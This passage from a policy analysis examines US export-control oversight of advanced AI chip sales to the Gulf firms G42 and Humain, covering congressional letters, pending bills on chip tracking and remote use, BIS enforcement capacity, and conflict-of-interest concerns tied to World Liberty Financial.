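Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, responded to the UAE rule on the day BIS announced it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) also published her letter to Lutnick of 5 August, which asks:

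1. What analysis of the national security risks did Commerce do before upgrading the UAE?
2. Why did the UAE join Country Group A:5 without belonging to any multilateral export control regime?
3. Did the Energy, Defense and State departments take part, and did any department raise concerns?
4. How will BIS prevent the diversion of goods that companies can now send under License Exception STA?
5. What analysis did Commerce do of the UAE's history as a transshipment point to China and Iran?
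6. What analysis did it do of the risk that entities linked to China's military or intelligence services could access G42's chips?
7. Does BIS plan to add other countries outside the regimes to Group A:5?

She asked for copies of the analyses mentioned in the first, fifth and sixth questions, or an explanation if Commerce had done none. The sixth question is the most relevant to enforcement because it covers access as well as shipment. The fourth question does not concern G42's chips because G42 cannot use STA.

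Warren did not ask whether G42 had met its November 2025 conditions, or whether those conditions still apply to the chips it received before July. As ranking member, she could request the licence applications and compliance reports under the confidentiality law, and she may have done so privately. Commerce does not appear to have publicly answered her seven questions.

### Republican criticism of Commerce

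Some Republicans distrusted G42 before the Trump administration approved its purchases. In July 2024, Republican lawmakers said they were deeply concerned about Microsoft's deal with the company, according to a Reuters report that the House Democrats cite. By late 2026, Republicans mainly complained that Commerce was failing to keep chips out of China.

On 1 December 2026, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had backed out of a hearing. Kennedy said there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the chip controls. Hanson (2026) notes in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* that Kennedy had offered no specific evidence that Commerce knowingly let chips reach China.

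Lutnick then agreed to testify on 17 December. The Senate Banking Committee nevertheless voted on 3 December to let its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, issue a subpoena if Lutnick does not appear. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) report in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that another Republican, Thom Tillis, pushed for the vote and that nobody audibly opposed it.

The senators want to ask Lutnick about reports that he delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company under criminal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that threaten national security, but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick's testimony could show how Commerce handles a politically awkward case, which is relevant because Commerce would also have to decide whether to act against G42 or Humain.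 Warren can also raise the UAE rule at the hearing.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills could add to the Gulf safeguards. Congress is trying to pass three of them as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). This improves their chances, because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century.

Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the annual defense bill (NDAA) in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chinese government soon denounced the plan to add three export control measures to the bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Senator Tim Scott signalled his support for the first time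 on 3 December. The sponsors needed only his approval to attach the measures, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it.

| Bill | Main effect | Relevance to G42 and Humain | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | High: it concerns where exported chips are | Cleared for the NDAA |
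| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; targets Chinese remote use of chips abroad; lets Congress block some other licences | Mainly the remote use provisions | Cleared for the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chip manufacturing equipment | None directly | Cleared for the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS explicit power to control remote use of chips | High: it would strengthen the legal basis for rules on renting chips | Passed the House in January 2026; not among the three NDAA bills |
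| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern | Could delay deliveries, but would not control how the companies use chips | Dropped from the previous NDAA; reintroduced in November 2025 |

#### Tracking chips by law

The Chip Security Act would matter most for G42, because the July rule does not require the company to report where its chips are. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Warren introduced the Senate bill. The draft would allow checks through facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

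An attestation gives BIS much weaker evidence than an inspection or a signed signal because it depends on the operator's honesty. If Commerce accepted attestations alone, the law would make G42's assurances legally binding but not much easier to check. A requirement that begins when a chip leaves the United States also might not cover chips already in the Gulf.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it when asked.

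Nvidia's actions have since weakened the feasibility objection. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. If Nvidia counts G42 and Humain as neoclouds, they would have to use the software, which had been optional.

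#### Remote use and priority for American buyers

The remote use provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which come from Republican Senator Dave McCormick, address Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centers. The November 2026 BIS rule already requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, but a law would be harder to reverse because BIS could relax its own rule without asking Congress.

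The act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for some other chip sales. Congress could not use this power to stop a sale to G42 as long as the company needs no licence. The power could apply to sales to Humain only if the act's final text treated Saudi Arabia as a country of concern.

The GAIN AI Act addresses the senators' 2025 complaint about chip shortages, not the security of chips after delivery. The Senate passed the original version in October 2025 as part of that year's defence bill. Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove it, and Warren and Banks introduced a separate bill the next month. Warren says it would cover the UAE, but she helped write it before BIS upgraded the UAE.

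### Judging secret conditions

Analysts with different views of the sales want Commerce to disclose more about the security requirements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute supports the approvals but wants the requirements published. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank that is more critical, wants BIS to clarify them. It recommends following proposals from experts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, including US cybersecurity standards and reports on security measures.

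In May 2025, Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* that the deals should be judged by their details. They wrote that several factors would show whether Trump had used America's "considerable leverage" to minimize risk. Outsiders cannot complete that assessment for the November approvals without the licence terms.

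The best reply is that BIS can enforce a condition without publishing it. The agency and the parties know the terms, and congressional committees can ask to see them. BIS enforces its other licences under the same secrecy.

The terms may also be strong. In October 2025, a month before the approvals, Chavez expected the licences for both Gulf countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs and auditable systems, and give the United States inspection rights. Those terms would give BIS much of what it needs to investigate a suspicious customer, but Commerce has never confirmed that the licences include them.

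Secrecy therefore hides whether BIS is enforcing the conditions, though it does not make them unenforceable. If the licences require an annual inspection and BIS skips it, nobody outside the government and the companies would know one was due.

BIS could describe how the November conditions work, as Chavez did for Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, whose text is also secret. Under that agreement, a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE or for either of Humain's projects with Amazon and Nvidia.

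### The size of BIS

The American Security Project doubts that BIS has the resources for the job, noting that the agency laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget. Even in 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that BIS needed another $25 million to modernize and carry out its mandate. Kessler told Congress in 2026 that his enforcement staff were spread too thin.

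Supporters of the sales can answer that G42 and Humain are unusually easy to supervise, because they are known buyers with relatively few large sites. BIS's enforcement budget has also grown since 2025. A few officers specializing in the Gulf could do more there than one would expect from BIS's overall workload.

American companies could also do some of the work. Amazon will operate machines in Riyadh, and Nvidia can collect data through Fleet Intelligence. If G42's common operating picture worked as Helberg described, BIS would need fewer people on site.

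But BIS would still need staff who could test the data and question the companies that supplied it. Nvidia earns money from the chips it would be helping to monitor, and recent testimony has raised doubts about its role. According to Democratic Senator Andy Kim, the company's general counsel testified that Commerce had given him direct access to shape export control rules before it issued them. Kim said the lawyer had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is a good reason for BIS to check Nvidia's measurements independently, though it does not show that they are false.

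The argument that BIS has too few staff is strongest for the work of tracing the owners behind thousands of customer accounts. BIS could probably spare an officer to count racks at two companies, but tracing owners takes more time and different skills, and new software would not remove that work.

### Remote use and smuggling

Scholars writing for CSIS warned that someone could divert a chip's computing power "even if the physical hardware remains secure". The Democratic senators had the same concern in May 2025, when they raised the possibility that Chinese military models could be trained in the Gulf. In her August 2026 letter, Warren emphasizes smuggling more and calls the UAE a leading hub for illicit transshipment to the Middle East and China.

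There is more public evidence of smuggling in the chip trade as a whole. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China, and American prosecutors have brought smuggling cases. No public case involves forbidden remote use of the chips that Commerce approved in November 2025.

Until November 2026, an ordinary Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad without breaking the export rules. Unless the secret licence terms banned such rentals, prosecutors would have had no violation to pursue, so a lack of cases is weak evidence about how many Chinese customers there were.

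For G42 and Humain, remote use seems a more likely way for China to benefit than smuggling. Smugglers would have to remove heavy equipment from a known site, and the company would then have to explain the missing chips. An operator that rents computing power to a disguised Chinese customer still has all its chips, so it can collect the rent and pass every inventory check. However, CSIS did not rank the two risks, and nobody has published measurements of either at the Gulf sites.

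Prohibited remote use is easier to end, once discovered, than the use of smuggled chips, which can continue for years. The operator can close the account the same day, and contracts, payments and logs may help investigators identify the customer. But closing the account does not recover a model the customer has already trained and downloaded, so monitoring has to catch a prohibited training run before it finishes.

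### Counting large clusters

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought people exaggerated the smuggling risk. According to a June 2025 Reuters report, he told a conference that advanced AI chips come in server racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so officials could easily verify that the racks were where they should be.

Sacks was largely right about the diversion of a whole cluster, because a few hundred identical racks are easier to find than loose chips in a suitcase, and inspecting a random sample would probably reveal a large loss. Even critics of the administration want this kind of check. Warren described the aim of the Chip Security Act as having exporters tag every chip "so we can tell what country it goes to".

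He assumes that somebody will do the count, but BIS has not announced a visit to either company. He also does not address remote customers. A successful count would address Warren's concern about transshipment but not the concern about access in her sixth question.

### American leverage over the companies

CSIS makes the clearest case for using chip sales to influence the UAE. The Biden administration reasoned that foreign governments would accept conditions in return for better technology than China could supply at scale. CSIS judged that the approach had worked with G42 "for now", because the company had reportedly given up Chinese investments and equipment to get Nvidia chips.

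This is better evidence than a promise of future compliance, because G42 made real sacrifices before it received what it wanted. It also suggests that leverage is greatest before the first shipment, when a buyer has more to lose from a refusal than one with a working data center. The prospect of future sales prolongs the pressure, while a threat to withhold servicing would work more slowly.

Chavez thinks the United States has to make a deliberate effort to keep its leverage. Otherwise, he warns, the Gulf projects could use American technology and still harm American interests. He also sees China improving its chips and expanding its cloud services abroad, which would give buyers an alternative.

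Defenders of the sales draw a different conclusion from the same Chinese alternative. According to The Jerusalem Post, they argue that excluding the UAE would push it toward Beijing, while controlled access would keep it closer to the United States. Soliman makes a similar case for the November approvals, arguing that they tie the Gulf's growth to American technology and help expand the total computing power available to the American side. CSIS accepts part of this argument, warning that the United States could lose its lead if it cannot expand AI infrastructure quickly enough.

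These arguments are hard to combine. A threat to withhold American chips has less force if the UAE can easily turn to China. Washington can insist on strict conditions with less fear of losing the UAE while American chips are much better than China's, but the case for leverage weakens as China catches up.

Washington must also be willing to refuse a sale. The administration wants Emirati investment and military help, so a refusal would hurt the United States too. It can still refuse each new licence for Humain, but in July 2026 it gave up that option for G42, at least until the exemption expires in April 2027.

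### Reactions to the July 2026 rule

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) criticized that decision in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, arguing that the administration had significantly relaxed the controls and that it was unclear what the United States got in return. Their objection is partly about bargaining, since the July rule sets no quantity limit for G42 and states no security duties for the company.

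Warren objected to the precedent of adding a country to Group A:5 when it belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, and wrote that the UAE had not even tried to join one. Membership is some evidence of how a country treats sensitive goods, but it does not prove that the country's companies will screen remote customers well, because the regimes were designed mainly for physical goods, software and technical knowledge.

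Career staff at Commerce had warned about the risks, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Three former officials who knew of the staff's reports and two other people familiar with the matter told Politico that the administration ignored the warnings. Warren's letter cites this article for her claim that the administration overruled career staff's recommendations.

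The warnings deserve some weight because the staff would have seen licensing and enforcement information that outsiders lack. But the sources were anonymous. The staff reports are also not public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the staff had evidence against G42 or were worried about the UAE in general. In its public case for the rule, BIS does not answer the reported warnings point by point.

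Officials had similar doubts before the November approvals. Concern about China delayed the UAE's chip purchases in 2025 while officials debated whether to sell directly to Sheikh Tahnoun's company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. Warren quotes the Journal as reporting that intercepted communications showed China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The reported intercepts don't show that G42 agreed to help or that China succeeded.

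The rule's defenders deny that it weakens security. Combs reported in July that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's subsidiary Core42, had publicly disputed commentary on the rule that he considered "inaccurate". Al Kaissi has an obvious interest in the outcome, and his claim that the change strengthens security would be easier to accept if G42 published its remaining duties under agreements with the US government.

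### The World Liberty Financial investment

Critics also doubt that the administration would punish G42 even if BIS found a violation. Their main evidence is Sheikh Tahnoun's investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The House Oversight Democrats' letter gives these details, largely from press reports:

- Aryam, a firm belonging to Sheikh Tahnoun, invested $500 million for a 49 percent stake.
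- Of the first $250 million, about $187 million went to Trump family entities. Trump personally owns 70 percent of one of them.
- Another $31 million went to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, the president's special envoy.
- G42's chief executive and general counsel took two of the five board seats, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

MGX, an Emirati investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, also used World Liberty's USD1 for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to a dollar. In the July rule, BIS promised to review MGX's chip applications favourably. Warren put Trump's gain from the World Liberty stake at $263 million in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

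Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and "there are no conflicts of interest", according to a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This answers the charge that Trump manages the business himself, but not the concern that he benefits financially, because he can profit from assets that somebody else manages. His children are also not independent of the company, since Eric Trump sits on its board.

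Sheikh Tahnoun invested before the administration agreed to sell chips to G42, and the public learned of his stake only after the November approvals. This timing is consistent with the critics' suspicion that the investment influenced the decision, but does not prove it. The House Democrats asked for an investigation because they could not tell from press reports whether it had.

Humain's approval suggests that the administration had a wider Gulf policy that did not depend on the World Liberty stake. Commerce gave Humain the same ceiling as G42 on the same day, and the congressional letters contain no allegation that Humain owned part of World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect, because the senators wrote in their May 2025 letter that Saudi as well as Emirati funds had bought Trump family cryptocurrencies.

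The July rule is harder to interpret because it helped the UAE and not Saudi Arabia. A financial motive, the UAE's support in the war with Iran, or both could explain the difference. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI* presents the rule as a reward for that support. Either motive could make Washington reluctant to punish G42 later.

The financial tie could affect enforcement even if no one traded chips for money. A BIS official who found unexplained gaps in G42's records would have to recommend action against a company whose chief executive sat on a board with the president's son. The official might do so anyway, and no public evidence shows that anyone at BIS has held back a case against G42. But the decision to pursue a serious violation would probably reach political appointees, and the tie gives the public a reason to doubt their independence.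 That reason does not apply to Humain in the same way.
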